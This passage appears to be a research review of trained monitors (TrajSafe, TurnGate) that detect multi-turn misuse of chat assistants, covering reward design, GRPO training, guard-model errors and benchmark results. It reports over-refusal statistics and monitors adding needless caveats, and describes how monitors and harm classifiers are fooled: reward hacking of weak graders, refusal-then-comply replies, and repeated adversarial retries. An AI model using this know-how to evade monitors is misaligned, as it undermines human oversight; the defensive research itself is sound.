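At least one of the two figures for Qwen3Guard must be wrong, because a monitor that has to flag every benign chat to catch 90% of attacks can't have an AUC above 0.95. Llama Guard 3's AUC is low enough to be compatible with its false alarm rate. Both models scored close to 1 on synthetic conversations, so a purely synthetic test would have hidden the difference between them.

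The threshold chosen on synthetic data was too strict for the new conversations. At that threshold, CRA-Net missed most of these attacks and raised false alarms in only 1.8% of the benign chats. An operator could use ordinary chats, which are easy to find, to set a better threshold, but would still need scarce real harmful conversations to measure what share of the attacks it catches.

Another problem with the test is that every harmful conversation comes from CoSafe and every benign one from ShareGPT. The two collections may differ in topics, writing style and the assistant that wrote the replies. CRA-Net uses the length of each reply as an input, so it could score higher if one collection has longer replies. It wasn't trained on either collection, so it can't have memorised their differences, but a pattern it learned from synthetic data might happen to match them. The AUC of 0.919 is therefore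 only weak evidence that CRA-Net recognises harmful intent in human writing. A better test would have the same people pursue both harmful and benign goals with the same assistant.

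## How the monitor is trained

TrajSafe and TurnGate are both trained with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. TrajSafe's reward depends on the outcome of the whole conversation, while TurnGate receives a reward at every turn.

### Teaching TrajSafe its twelve actions

TrajSafe starts as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta with about three billion parameters. In the supervised stage, it learns to write its reasoning, feedback and explanation in a fixed format and to use all of its available actions. Guo and colleagues produced the training examples for this stage by simulating dialogues from 50 malicious and 50 benign scenarios.

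The simulated monitor chose some interventions far more often than others, which would have left few examples of the rarer ones. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced each intervention it chose with one drawn uniformly at random from the eleven interventions. They kept every decision to pass.

This gives every action about the same number of examples, so families with more actions get more examples. Probing, shaping and diverting contain three actions each, and each family supplies about 27% of the interventions. Hard refusal is a single action and supplies 9%.

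The replacement keeps the timing of interventions but randomizes their type. A request for covert surveillance may get a question about what the user literally means, and a merely ambiguous request may get a flat refusal. The model can learn from these examples how to write each type of intervention, but it has to learn from reinforcement learning which type suits the situation.

### Branching conversations

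For reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues use 500 other scenarios and train only the monitor, keeping the user model and the assistant frozen. Any rise in the average reward must therefore come from the monitor or from chance. The assistant at this stage is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is smaller than the assistants in the tests. Training with it takes less compute, but a monitor trained with a weak assistant may learn to give advice that suits weak assistants.

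Each training example begins with one goal. The user sends a message, and the monitor writes two outputs, each of which may be a pass or an intervention. The assistant responds to each output, creating two conversations. In each conversation, the user replies and the monitor again writes two outputs. The number of conversations doubles each turn, from 2 in the first to 32 in the fifth and last. The program keeps at most 16 after each turn.

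Generating the conversations as a tree saves work because they share openings. Sixteen separate five-turn conversations would take 80 user messages, 80 monitor outputs and 80 replies. The tree takes 31 user messages, 62 monitor outputs and 62 replies, even counting the 16 conversations that the program discards at the end.

Branching also makes the comparison fairer. Suppose the monitor passes in one branch and asks a question in the other. The branches are identical up to that point, so a difference in the final reward comes from this choice or from chance in the later turns. With separate conversations, the difference could also come from the user opening with an easier message in one of them.

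### Comparing each conversation with its group

The update builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one and compares several attempts at the same task. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula:

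Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here Rᵢ is the reward of conversation i and Aᵢ is its advantage. Suppose four conversations about the same malicious goal have rewards of 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.45. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the advantages are about +1.0, +1.0, −0.9 and −1.1. Training makes the monitor's outputs in the first two conversations more probable and those in the last two less probable. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with other methods, because each sample's advantage is determined entirely by comparison with the other samples for the same prompt. TrajSafe's groups contain up to 16 conversations.

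In a tree, these conversations share some of the monitor's outputs. If the program prunes both halves of the tree equally, each of the two outputs at turn 1 appears in eight of the 16 conversations and receives the combined advantage of all eight. The monitor therefore learns whether an early decision led to good conversations on average, even if some went wrong later.

Two limits keep the updates small. For each token, let r be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the monitor wrote it. The objective uses the smaller of r × A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where A is the advantage and clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, making a token more than 20% more probable doesn't increase the objective further. The second limit is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the fine-tuned model, which is zero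 when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. This penalty discourages changes that increase reward but make the monitor lose its format.

*RePO* (2025) points out that the group comparison gives every attempt an advantage of zero if they all earn the same reward, which happens when a task is too easy or too hard. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify tiny differences in reward. If half the conversations in a group earn 1.000 and the other half 0.995, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0.

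### What TrajSafe's reward encourages

The reward for a conversation is

R = 0.5 × (1 − h) + 0.5 × s

The harm score h comes from a classifier that reads the finished conversation, and it runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The other score, s, depends on the goal label and on how often the monitor intervened. With n interventions in T turns, the rules are:

- for a benign goal, s is 1 if n = 0, and otherwise 0.3 × (T − n)/T;
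- for a malicious goal, s is 0 if n = 0, 1 if n is 1 or 2, and otherwise 1 − 0.3 × (n − 2), with a minimum of 0.

The table works this out for conversations of five turns.

| Interventions | Malicious goal, h = 0.1 | Benign goal, h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the user is benign, the monitor's first intervention carries a penalty of 0.38, and each later one adds only 0.03. This strongly discourages the monitor from starting to intervene with a benign user, but hardly discourages it from continuing once it has started. If it wrongly intervenes at turn 1, advising the assistant at all four remaining turns adds only 0.12 to the penalty.

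When the user is malicious, the third intervention carries a penalty of 0.15, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the harm score h by more than 0.3. The penalty keeps the monitor from intervening at every turn, but it could also lead the monitor to let a third dangerous request through if that request barely changes the harm score.

The jump from 0.45 to 0.95 has the largest effect. It rewards the monitor for intervening at least once in every malicious conversation, even one where the user has not yet asked for anything harmful. A monitor that rightly stays silent when the assistant gives away nothing dangerous still loses half the available reward. A failed intervention can even earn more than justified silence. One intervention in a conversation that ends with h = 0.9 earns 0.55, while silence in a conversation that ends with h = 0.1 earns 0.45.

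The value of s also doesn't depend on when the monitor intervenes. A caveat added to a harmless first answer gets the same s as a refusal at the decisive moment. Early intervention can be justified, since a question at turn 1 may reveal a plan before the assistant has contributed to it. But many honest users send the same opening messages, and the monitor doesn't have access to the label that made an early intervention correct in training.

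The penalty on benign conversations discourages the monitor from intervening. Suppose the monitor has not yet intervened, and an intervention would leave h unchanged. The monitor would gain 0.50 by intervening if the user is malicious and lose 0.38 if the user is benign, so intervening raises its expected reward when the probability of a malicious goal exceeds 0.38/(0.38 + 0.50), or 43%. GRPO rescales the rewards for each goal separately, which makes the gain and the loss count about equally and moves the break-even point closer to 50%.

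Both figures are for a training set in which half the goals are malicious, a far larger share than in real traffic. If a monitor outputs a suspicion score, an operator can correct for this by raising the threshold. TrajSafe writes advice and has no threshold, so correcting for the difference would require changing the training data or the reward.

Although the reward treats all interventions alike, Guo and colleagues report that the trained monitor favours diverting and probing when it intervenes in malicious conversations. This may be because these actions lower h more than the others. The preference could also come from the supervised stage, where diverting and probing together made up six of every eleven interventions and hard refusal made up one.

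### TurnGate's reward for each turn

TurnGate starts from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and outputs a single token, 0 for block or 1 for pass. Shen and colleagues derive the correct answer for each turn from the closure turn. Passes are much more common than blocks in such data. If every conversation had four turns and half of them were harmful, one example in eight would be labeled block, and a model that always passed would be right 87.5% of the time.

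To counter this, they multiply the loss on each example by a weight proportional to the size of its turn reward. The higher the value of a timely block, the more the few examples at closure count. The turn reward uses the constants of the stopping objective:

| Decision | Before closure | At closure | Benign conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | +u_ben | −c_miss | +u_ben |
| Block | −c_early × (1 − φ) | +u_hit | −c_fp |

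As before, φ is the credit for an early block. The turn rewards don't add up exactly to the stopping objective, which pays u_ben once for a completed benign conversation. Here TurnGate earns u_ben for every correct pass, including passes in harmful conversations. (Read literally, the published formula also charges the early-block penalty in benign conversations, because an infinite closure turn comes after every other turn.)

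Reinforcement learning then takes into account that decisions affect what follows, since a block forgoes all later rewards. Shen and colleagues start at the last turn and work backwards:

Aₜ = R̂ₜ + γλ × Aₜ₊₁

Here R̂ₜ is the turn reward, normalised within the group of conversations that share a starting request. The numbers γ and λ determine how much later rewards count, and the advantage after the last turn is set to 0. As an illustration, take a conversation that closes at turn 4, set all the constants to 1, φ to t/t* and γλ to 0.9, and skip the normalisation:

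| What the monitor does | Turn rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks at turn 4 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 3.44, 2.71, 1.90, 1.00 |
| Blocks at turn 2 | +1, −0.5 | 0.55, −0.50 |
| Never blocks | +1, +1, +1, −1 | 1.98, 1.09, 0.10, −1.00 |

Passing at turn 3 is correct in both the first and last rows, but its advantage is 1.90 in the first and 0.10 in the last because the recursion carries the result of turn 4 back to turn 3. Normalisation can make the smaller advantage negative. If the four rewards in the last row formed their own group, each correct pass would be normalised to +0.58 and the miss to −1.73. The advantage at turn 3 would then be −0.98, so training would discourage a correct decision.

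This pressure to block early makes sense if the monitor would miss the closure turn anyway, because an early block is better than no block. The pressure should fade as the monitor gets better at recognising closure, but until then it pushes the monitor to block too soon.

If all the constants were 1 and there were no normalisation, never blocking would get a total reward of 2 and blocking at turn 2 would get only 0.5, so a miss would be rewarded more than an early block. The penalty for a miss would have to exceed 2.5 to reverse this. The paper doesn't list the values Shen and colleagues used.

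On their project page, Shen and colleagues call the method generalised advantage estimation, which usually corrects each reward with a learned prediction of future rewards. Their published formula has no such prediction. The final update resembles TrajSafe's, with clipping and a KL penalty, but it measures changes in probability against a fixed reference model.

### Stored and newly generated conversations

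TurnGate learns from stored conversations, so its reinforcement learning needs neither a simulated user nor an assistant, and the monitor can train on the same conversations repeatedly. Shen and colleagues used two GPUs for training and a third for evaluation.

For TrajSafe, a stored conversation is useful only up to the first intervention. If the monitor tells the assistant to ask whose phone it is, the user's next message in the record is still a response to the assistant's original reply. Only a newly generated conversation can show whether the assistant follows the advice, whether the user gives up, rephrases the request or switches to a legitimate one, and how much harm results.

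New conversations take more computing because all three models have to write them during training. They are also informative only to the extent that the simulated user behaves like a real one. Since Guo and colleagues keep the user model fixed, TrajSafe can learn to exploit that model's habits. If the user model tends to drop its goal after a certain kind of question, the monitor will earn a high reward for asking that kind of question, even if real users would lie in response.

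TurnGate avoids that risk during reinforcement learning, but its training includes no reactions to an intervention. Shen and colleagues propose extending TurnGate to conversations that continue after a block, which would require new conversations or recordings in which a monitor had already stepped in.

### What each stage of TrajSafe's training added

Guo and colleagues compared TrajSafe after the supervised stage, after standard GRPO with separate conversations, and after the full method with branching. The table gives the harm score, with the number of harmful conversations out of 132 in brackets.

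| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 40.91% (54) | 5.30% (7) |
| Followed by standard GRPO | 20.45% (27) | 3.03% (4) |
| Followed by GRPO with branching | 9.85% (13) | 0.76% (1) |

On Llama-3.1-8B, each step at least halved the number of harmful conversations. On GPT-5-mini, each step also reduced the number, but by only three conversations.

Guo and colleagues report only the harm score for standard GRPO, which makes the effect of branching less certain. The branching version might have intervened more often or refused more benign requests than the standard one. Guo and colleagues also didn't test the two parts of the reward, h and s, separately, so either one could account for most of the first step's success.

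With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the supervised monitor intervened in 70.45% of turns in malicious conversations and 22.62% in benign ones. The finished monitor intervened in 40.35% and 5.41%. Needless refusals fell from 22 to 17 of the 146 benign conversations. The finished monitor prevented more harm with fewer interventions, which is what the reward was meant to achieve.

The monitor intervened in 40.35% of turns, which is close to the limit of two interventions in five turns, above which the reward applies a penalty. It may have learned to intervene as often as this limit allows. It intervened less often with GPT-5-mini, in 26.69% of turns, so it doesn't follow a fixed quota.

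### What each stage of TurnGate's training added

Shen and colleagues trained four versions of the same model, the first on labels for whole conversations and the other three on labels for each turn. Their F1 score combines the share of benign conversations that the monitor lets through with a score on harmful conversations, which gives partial credit, φ = η/t*, when the monitor blocks early.

| Training | F1 | Benign conversations passed | Missed | Blocked early | Blocked at closure |
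|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation labels | 0.568 | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| Plain turn labels | 0.361 | 93.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Weighted turn labels | 0.610 | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| Weighted labels, then reinforcement learning | 0.699 | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

In Shen and colleagues' results, the version trained on whole conversations scores well above the one trained with plain turn labels, although they write that it does worse than the turn-level methods across the board. The whole-conversation version learns to call every part of a harmful conversation harmful, so it blocks early and stops 39% of benign users. The version with plain turn labels sees mostly passes in training and lets nearly three quarters of the harmful conversations through. Precise labels helped little until weighting made up for how few turns were labeled "block".

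Weighting may help partly because it has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for blocking. The weighted model blocks more conversations of every kind, and the plain model could do the same if it blocked whenever the probability of the token 0 exceeded, say, 20% instead of 50%. Shen and colleagues don't report testing this.

A lower threshold doesn't explain the gain from reinforcement learning as easily, because the share of harmful conversations TurnGate missed fell from 37.9% to 17.7%, while the share of benign conversations it blocked rose only from 16.0% to 16.6%. But early blocks account for 13 of the 20 percentage points by which misses fell, and blocks at closure for only seven. This is consistent with the advantage formula's pressure toward earlier turns, although the unpublished penalties could have had the same effect. If early blocks get no credit, F1 improves by less,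 but it still rises from 0.487 to 0.553.

Reinforcement learning increased false alarms more when the monitor was tested on a subject it hadn't been trained on. When Shen and colleagues trained on chemistry and tested on cybersecurity, reinforcement learning cut misses from 72.1% to 50.3%, but the share of benign conversations that passed also fell, from 93.1% to 86.3%. When they trained on cybersecurity and tested on chemistry, that share fell from 86.7% to 73.9%.

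Rewarding every turn doesn't always help. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant to assess the user's intent and state a decision, such as "comply" or "refuse", before each reply. Normally only the last turn, where the attack reaches its goal, was rewarded. When the reward was spread evenly over all the turns, the assistant became less safe, though it also refused fewer harmless requests. Most turns in an attack are innocent, so rewarding them all equally mainly teaches the assistant to comply. TurnGate's closure labels avoid this because they give each turn its own correct answer.

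All these comparisons involve little repetition, and chance can change results a great deal. Shen and colleagues ran every experiment with the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, and Guo and colleagues report a single result for each version. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to be safer in two runs that differed only in the seed. One model complied with 4.0% of harmful test requests and the other with 15.3%. That gap is about as large as the one between TrajSafe with and without branching.

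### Errors in the harm score

TrajSafe's harm score h comes from HarmAug-Guard, a 435-million-parameter model introduced in *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) and designed to be small enough for a mobile phone. It learned by imitating the much larger Llama Guard 3, a process called distillation. Its F1 is 0.83 on responses to HarmBench requests and 0.76 on the WildGuard test data, about the same as guard models many times its size.

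HarmAug-Guard was trained on single instructions, with or without a response, but Guo and colleagues give it transcripts of up to five turns. It may therefore miss the kind of harm that TrajSafe is supposed to prevent, where each answer is acceptable but the combination is dangerous. Llama Guard 3, the teacher model for HarmAug-Guard, missed almost all the harmful conversations in Shen and colleagues' tests.

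If the classifier gives all 16 conversations about a goal the same wrong score, the error cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, and the update depends only on s. Errors that vary with the wording do more damage. Suppose two conversations reveal the same dangerous information after one intervention each, but the reply in one of them opens with an apology, so the classifier scores that conversation 0.1 instead of 0.9. That conversation gets a reward of 0.95 while the other gets 0.55, and the monitor learns to give advice that produces apologies.

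Benign users have some protection from these errors. If the classifier wrongly gives a harmless conversation a score of 0.4, a monitor that stays silent still earns 0.80, while one that intervenes once would earn at most 0.62. Intervening would increase the reward only if it lowered the score by more than 0.76. There is no similar margin when the classifier misses harm in a malicious conversation, because the monitor earns full credit for one or two interventions and h is the only measure of whether they worked.

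Training can exploit a weak classifier. Lee, Seong and colleagues trained a model to write prompts that draw harmful answers from another model, using a classifier's harm score as the reward. With two older classifiers, the prompts earned a reward of 0.84 in training but scored 0.00 when judged by Llama Guard 3, so the model had learned to fool the classifier it was trained against. With HarmAug-Guard, the prompts earned 0.83 in training and 0.82 from Llama Guard 3. This agreement is only limited evidence that HarmAug-Guard is harder to fool, because Llama Guard 3 was its teacher and probably shares many of its errors. The experiment also rewarded high harm scores, whereas TrajSafe's training rewards low ones and so would exploit harm that the classifier misses.

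Guard models tend to miss the same harmful responses. Lee, Moon and colleagues studied Jev, a commercial safety judge that confidently rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe. WildGuard missed 16 of those 30 and Llama Guard 3 missed 15. If Llama Guard 3's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three. This overlap also affects TrajSafe's test results, because WildGuard judged the test conversations and HarmAug-Guard learned partly from the same training data as WildGuard. Harm that both models overlook would raise the reward in training and lower the harm score in the test. The drop from 54 harmful conversations to 13 may therefore be somewhat overstated.

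Lee, Moon and colleagues also measured how overlooked harm changes when developers train an assistant with such a judge. With Jev's probability as the reward, harmful replies that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all replies to harmful prompts in the main run, as measured by a second guard model. Harmful replies that Jev could recognise fell faster, so it overlooked a growing share of the remaining harm. When the same probability was turned into a yes-or-no reward, overlooked harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. With WildGuard's probability as the reward, overlooked harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, as measured by one of two reference judges, mostly because of replies that opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user wanted. The exact levels are doubtful because people who reviewed a sample of the replies that Jev had overlooked agreed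 with only 13.3% of the second model's flags.

These experiments used single messages and trained the assistant itself. A monitor has less control over the wording of replies, so it should find such gaps less easily. TrajSafe's reward also uses a graded harm score, which seems to be the safer choice. Graded scores leave fewer groups without a training signal, too. In Lee, Moon and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, 92% of the groups with harmful prompts gave no signal under the yes-or-no reward because all their rewards were equal, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability.

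Ma and colleagues argue that any reward based on a judge brings the judge's errors into training, so they propose a simple rule instead. The assistant earns 1 if its stated decision at the last turn matches the conversation's known label, meaning that it refuses in a harmful conversation or complies in a benign one, and 0 otherwise. It must also write a reply to the user, because otherwise it could earn the reward by stating a refusal and leaving the user without an answer.

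Neither reward was clearly better. Averaged over five multi-turn tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers in 90.4% of cases after training with the rule and 92.9% with a harm classifier. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 93.4% and 87.6%. Both rewards also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On one test of over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% with the rule and to 21.6% with the classifier.

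TrajSafe can't be trained on labels alone because the assistant writes the reply. Half of the monitor's reward, s, depends on the label and the number of interventions. Without the other half, h, the monitor could get the maximum reward in every malicious conversation by adding one mild caveat, regardless of what the assistant then revealed.

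## How well trained monitors work

Research groups measure monitors in different ways, so results from different papers are rarely comparable. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score | malicious conversations in which the assistant produces a harmful completion | how serious the harm is |
| Over-refusal rate | benign conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmless request | how many of these refusals the monitor caused |
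| Intervention rate | turns at which the monitor does anything but pass, averaged over conversations | whether the intervention changed the reply |
| Exact, early and missed blocks | harmful conversations whose first block comes at the closure turn, before it, or too late or never | false alarms |
| Recall at a fixed false alarm rate | harmful conversations caught at the most sensitive threshold within the limit | when the alarm came |
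| Time to detection | turns or steps before the first alarm | missed conversations, unless they count at full length |

Results on harmful conversations mean little without the false positive rate on benign conversations from the same test. A monitor that blocked every user's first message would have a harm score of zero, no misses and the shortest possible time to detection.

### TrajSafe on three assistants

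Guo and colleagues compared TrajSafe with three guard models and a monitor they prompted but did not train. Of the guard models, the table includes only the one that prevented the most harm, GPT-oss-safeguard running before the reply. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated for this report with Wilson's method, show which true rates are reasonably compatible with each count.

| Assistant | Monitor | Harmful conversations, of 132 | 95% interval | Needless refusals, of 146 |
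|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 114 | 79.5% to 91.2% | 13 |
| | prompted monitor | 72 | 46.0% to 62.8% | 50 |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 39 | 22.4% to 37.8% | 81 |
| | TrajSafe | 13 | 5.8% to 16.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 56 | 34.3% to 51.0% | 31 |
| | prompted monitor | 29 | 15.8% to 29.8% | 63 |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 19 | 9.4% to 21.4% | 91 |
| | TrajSafe | 1 | 0.1% to 4.2% | 32 |
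| GPT-5-mini | none | 19 | 9.4% to 21.4% | 18 |
| | prompted monitor | 13 | 5.8% to 16.1% | 39 |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 8 | 3.1% to 11.5% | 78 |
| | TrajSafe | 1 | 0.1% to 4.2% | 22 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-oss-safeguard prevented 75 harmful conversations but added 68 needless refusals, while TrajSafe prevented 101 and added four. Across all three assistants, TrajSafe slightly increased needless refusals, from 62 to 71 of 438.

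The published harm score of 0.76% for Qwen3-4B monitoring GPT-5-mini represents one conversation out of 132, which is still compatible with a true rate of 4%. The comparison with the guard on GPT-5-mini also rests on few cases, eight against one. If the two monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The differences on the two weaker assistants are too large to be due to chance.

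The guard was at a disadvantage, though, because the program gave the assistant a standard warning when the guard flagged something, while TrajSafe writes an instruction that fits the conversation. The experiment therefore compares the quality of the advice as well as the detection. GPT-oss-safeguard flagged 76% of the turns in malicious conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, and the assistant still produced harm in 39 of them. An operator who withheld the flagged replies would probably have prevented more harm, but also caused even more refusals. Unlike the guards, TrajSafe had also trained on scenarios from the same collections of malicious requests as the test.

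The prompted monitor intervened on 94% to 96% of the turns in benign conversations, so it hardly distinguished them from malicious ones. TrajSafe intervened on 5% to 6%. Conversations had about four turns each, so TrajSafe intervened roughly 30 times in the 146 benign conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, but there were only four more refusals. Most of these mistaken interventions seem to have led to a more cautious answer instead of a refusal.

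### What the grader may have missed

The WildGuard model classified replies as harmful or harmless. The confidence intervals account for chance variation in the choice of scenarios and in how the conversations went, but not for WildGuard's errors. WildGuard flagged only one of the 132 conversations in that test, so it wrongly flagged at most one, but it may have missed any number of harmful replies.

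WildGuard's misses could change the ranking of the monitors only if it missed a larger share of harm under some monitors than others. This may happen with TrajSafe, which often steers the assistant towards general or redirected answers. Uppaal and colleagues found that such answers can still be unsafe, and they may be harder to grade than direct instructions. If WildGuard overlooks them, TrajSafe would look better than it is, relative to having no monitor. People would have to read a sample of the conversations that WildGuard judged safe to find out how much this matters.

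### The cost to ordinary use

Guo and colleagues also ran the assistants on three tests unrelated to misuse. MMLU covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA asks questions that invite answers based on false beliefs, and MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps following instructions over several turns. The last row shows results for a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained to be safer instead of adding a monitor.

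| Assistant | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% | 40.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with TrajSafe | 68.3% | 40.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 38.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-4B with TrajSafe | 71.9% | 42.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 63.1% | 34.8% | 35.9% |

TrajSafe lowered the assistants' scores by at most about one percentage point on any test. The gain on TruthfulQA seems to come from the same caution that causes problems elsewhere. For example, Qwen3-4B on its own answered "Spanish" when asked which language all Hispanics can speak, but with TrajSafe's advice it said that Hispanic people speak various languages.

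The safety-trained Qwen3-4B lost 9 points on MMLU and more than 10 on MultiChallenge. This favours an external monitor, but the comparison is incomplete because Guo and colleagues report no harm score for that model on their benchmark.

Accuracy on exams also understates how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. TrajSafe intervened on about 13% of the MMLU questions and 18% of the TruthfulQA questions, although nobody asks these questions to do harm. The assistants usually got the same answer anyway, since adding a caveat doesn't make a correct choice wrong, but a person who wanted a plain answer might still notice the caveat. These intervention rates are two to three times the rate per turn in the main test's benign conversations, which suggests that TrajSafe is less reliable on material unlike its training conversations.

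Monitoring also makes each turn slower. On two H200 GPUs, Llama-3.1-8B took 9.6 seconds per turn alone, 12.9 with TrajSafe (+34%) and 18.3 with GPT-oss-safeguard (about +90%). Much of the difference between the monitors is due to size, as TrajSafe has about 3 billion parameters and GPT-oss-safeguard has 20 billion. These times were measured only on malicious conversations, where TrajSafe writes far more feedback than it would for ordinary users.

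### Unfamiliar malicious tasks

The AgentHarm test shows how much of TrajSafe's success carries over to tasks from a different source. The percentages are based on 52 tasks per assistant.

| Assistant | No monitor | GPT-oss-safeguard, before the reply | TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 harmful | 17 | 8 (8.0% to 27.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 harmful | 8 | 4 (3.0% to 18.2%) |

TrajSafe again did best on AgentHarm, but with so few tasks, its lead of four conversations on Qwen3-4B could easily be luck. It also prevented a smaller share of harmful conversations than on the main benchmark. On Qwen3-4B, one harmful conversation remained for every five that occurred without a monitor, up from one for every 56. On Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining share rose from about one in nine to about one in five.

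Stopping four fifths of the harm on unfamiliar tasks is still a good result. It is probably a better guide to new kinds of misuse than the 0.76% figure, though it comes without a figure for needless refusals.

### TurnGate's blocks

Shen and colleagues tested TurnGate on about 1,200 harmful and 1,200 benign conversations. It blocked 41.4% of the harmful ones exactly at the closure turn and 40.9% before it, and missed 17.7%. It also blocked 16.6% of the benign ones, all of them hard negatives.

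TurnGate stopped the user from receiving the decisive reply in 82.3% of the harmful conversations. Half of these blocks came too early, by about two turns, judging from the published average distance from closure.

The best guard model in the same test, Qwen3Guard, blocked 21.2% of the harmful conversations and 13.7% of the benign ones. TurnGate blocked almost four times as many harmful conversations and only slightly more benign ones. Like TrajSafe, TurnGate was trained on conversations from the same generator as the test conversations, so its advantage reflects both a better method and familiar data.

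The usual confidence interval is too narrow because the harmful conversations come from only about 60 goals, with 20 conversations for each. The miss rate is 17.7%, and its margin of error would be about 2 points if all 1,200 conversations were independent. If the 20 conversations about each goal always had the same outcome, the test would effectively contain 60 cases, and the margin would be about 10 points. The actual margin is between these two figures. For example, if the correlation between conversations about the same goal were 0.3, every 20 conversations would provide as much information as three independent ones, and the margin would be about 6 points.

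### From chemistry to cybersecurity

Shen and colleagues also trained TurnGate on one subject and tested it on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Exact | Early | Missed | Benign blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 42.0% | 46.3% | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 32.8% | 26.0% | 41.2% | 26.1% |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 39.9% | 39.3% | 20.8% | 7.1% |
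| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 26.9% | 22.8% | 50.3% | 13.7% |

On an unfamiliar subject, TurnGate's misses rose to between two and a half and three and a half times their level on the familiar one, and its false alarms rose too. A change of threshold can't explain both increases, because it would have lowered one kind of error while raising the other. TurnGate must therefore be worse at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones on unfamiliar subjects. Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate, but that seems to understate it, since the monitor misses half of the harmful conversations about cybersecurity.

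TurnGate had the highest F1 on both unfamiliar subjects, cybersecurity and chemistry. But F1 partly reflects good timing, and a simpler measure, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, gives a mixed result. The strongest untrained competitor was GPT-5.2 with instructions to work out the user's intention first. On cybersecurity, TurnGate's difference was 36 points and GPT-5.2's was 23. On chemistry, TurnGate caught 58.8% with 26.1% false alarms, a difference of 33 points, while GPT-5.2 caught 45.9% with 10.6%, a difference of 35. An operator with no training data for a new subject might do as well with a large general model, if they can afford to run it.

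The monitors trained and tested on one subject had far fewer false alarms (2.6% and 7.1%) than the version trained and tested on both (16.6%). These figures don't show whether training one monitor per subject helps, because the separate tests were probably easier or run differently. GPT-5.2, which had no training on these conversations, also blocked fewer benign ones in the separate tests (19.2% and 10.6%) than in the combined test (24.8%). If the conversations were the same, its combined figure should lie between the other two.

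### An adversary who keeps trying

In the live test mentioned earlier, a simulated adversary had five attempts per round. It got past TurnGate in 26% of cases with one round per goal and in just under 68% with five rounds.

Repetition alone could produce a rise of this size. If each round had an independent 26% chance of success, the adversary would achieve about 78% of goals within five rounds (1 − 0.74⁵). The observed figure is lower, presumably because some goals are so hard that repeated attempts still fail. The test therefore gives little evidence that the adversary found a lasting weakness in TurnGate. But if an operator lets users retry without limit, a low failure rate per attempt would become a high failure rate per user.

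The other defences did worse after five rounds. The adversary succeeded in about 77% of cases against a monitor that analysed the user's intention, and Qwen3Guard was little better than no monitor.

With the same five rounds, TurnGate lowered the attack success rate in 10 of 12 categories of harm from three other benchmarks. Malware and hacking was one of the two categories that did not improve, which is surprising because half of TurnGate's training conversations were about cybersecurity. Evidently, two sets of requests can share a subject label without being alike. TurnGate also reduced successful attacks when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the assistant it had trained with.

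Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate's own computation adds little delay. But TurnGate has to wait for the complete reply. Most chat services show a reply while the assistant is still writing it, and an operator who wanted to withhold the whole reply would have to stop doing this.

### Alarms inside the harm window

Pramod and colleagues test prompted monitors and guard models on agents, rather than trained monitors like TrajSafe and TurnGate, but their experiments separate noticing that a conversation is harmful from noticing it at the right time. In the table, the monitor is Gemma 4, and it raises false alarms on at most 10% of benign conversations. "Caught" is the share of harmful conversations with an alarm anywhere, and "in window" is the share whose first alarm falls inside the harm window.

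| What the monitor reads; what it judges | Split-up requests: caught | In window | Planted instructions: caught | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message; the action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Full history; the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Full history; the intent of the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | – | – |
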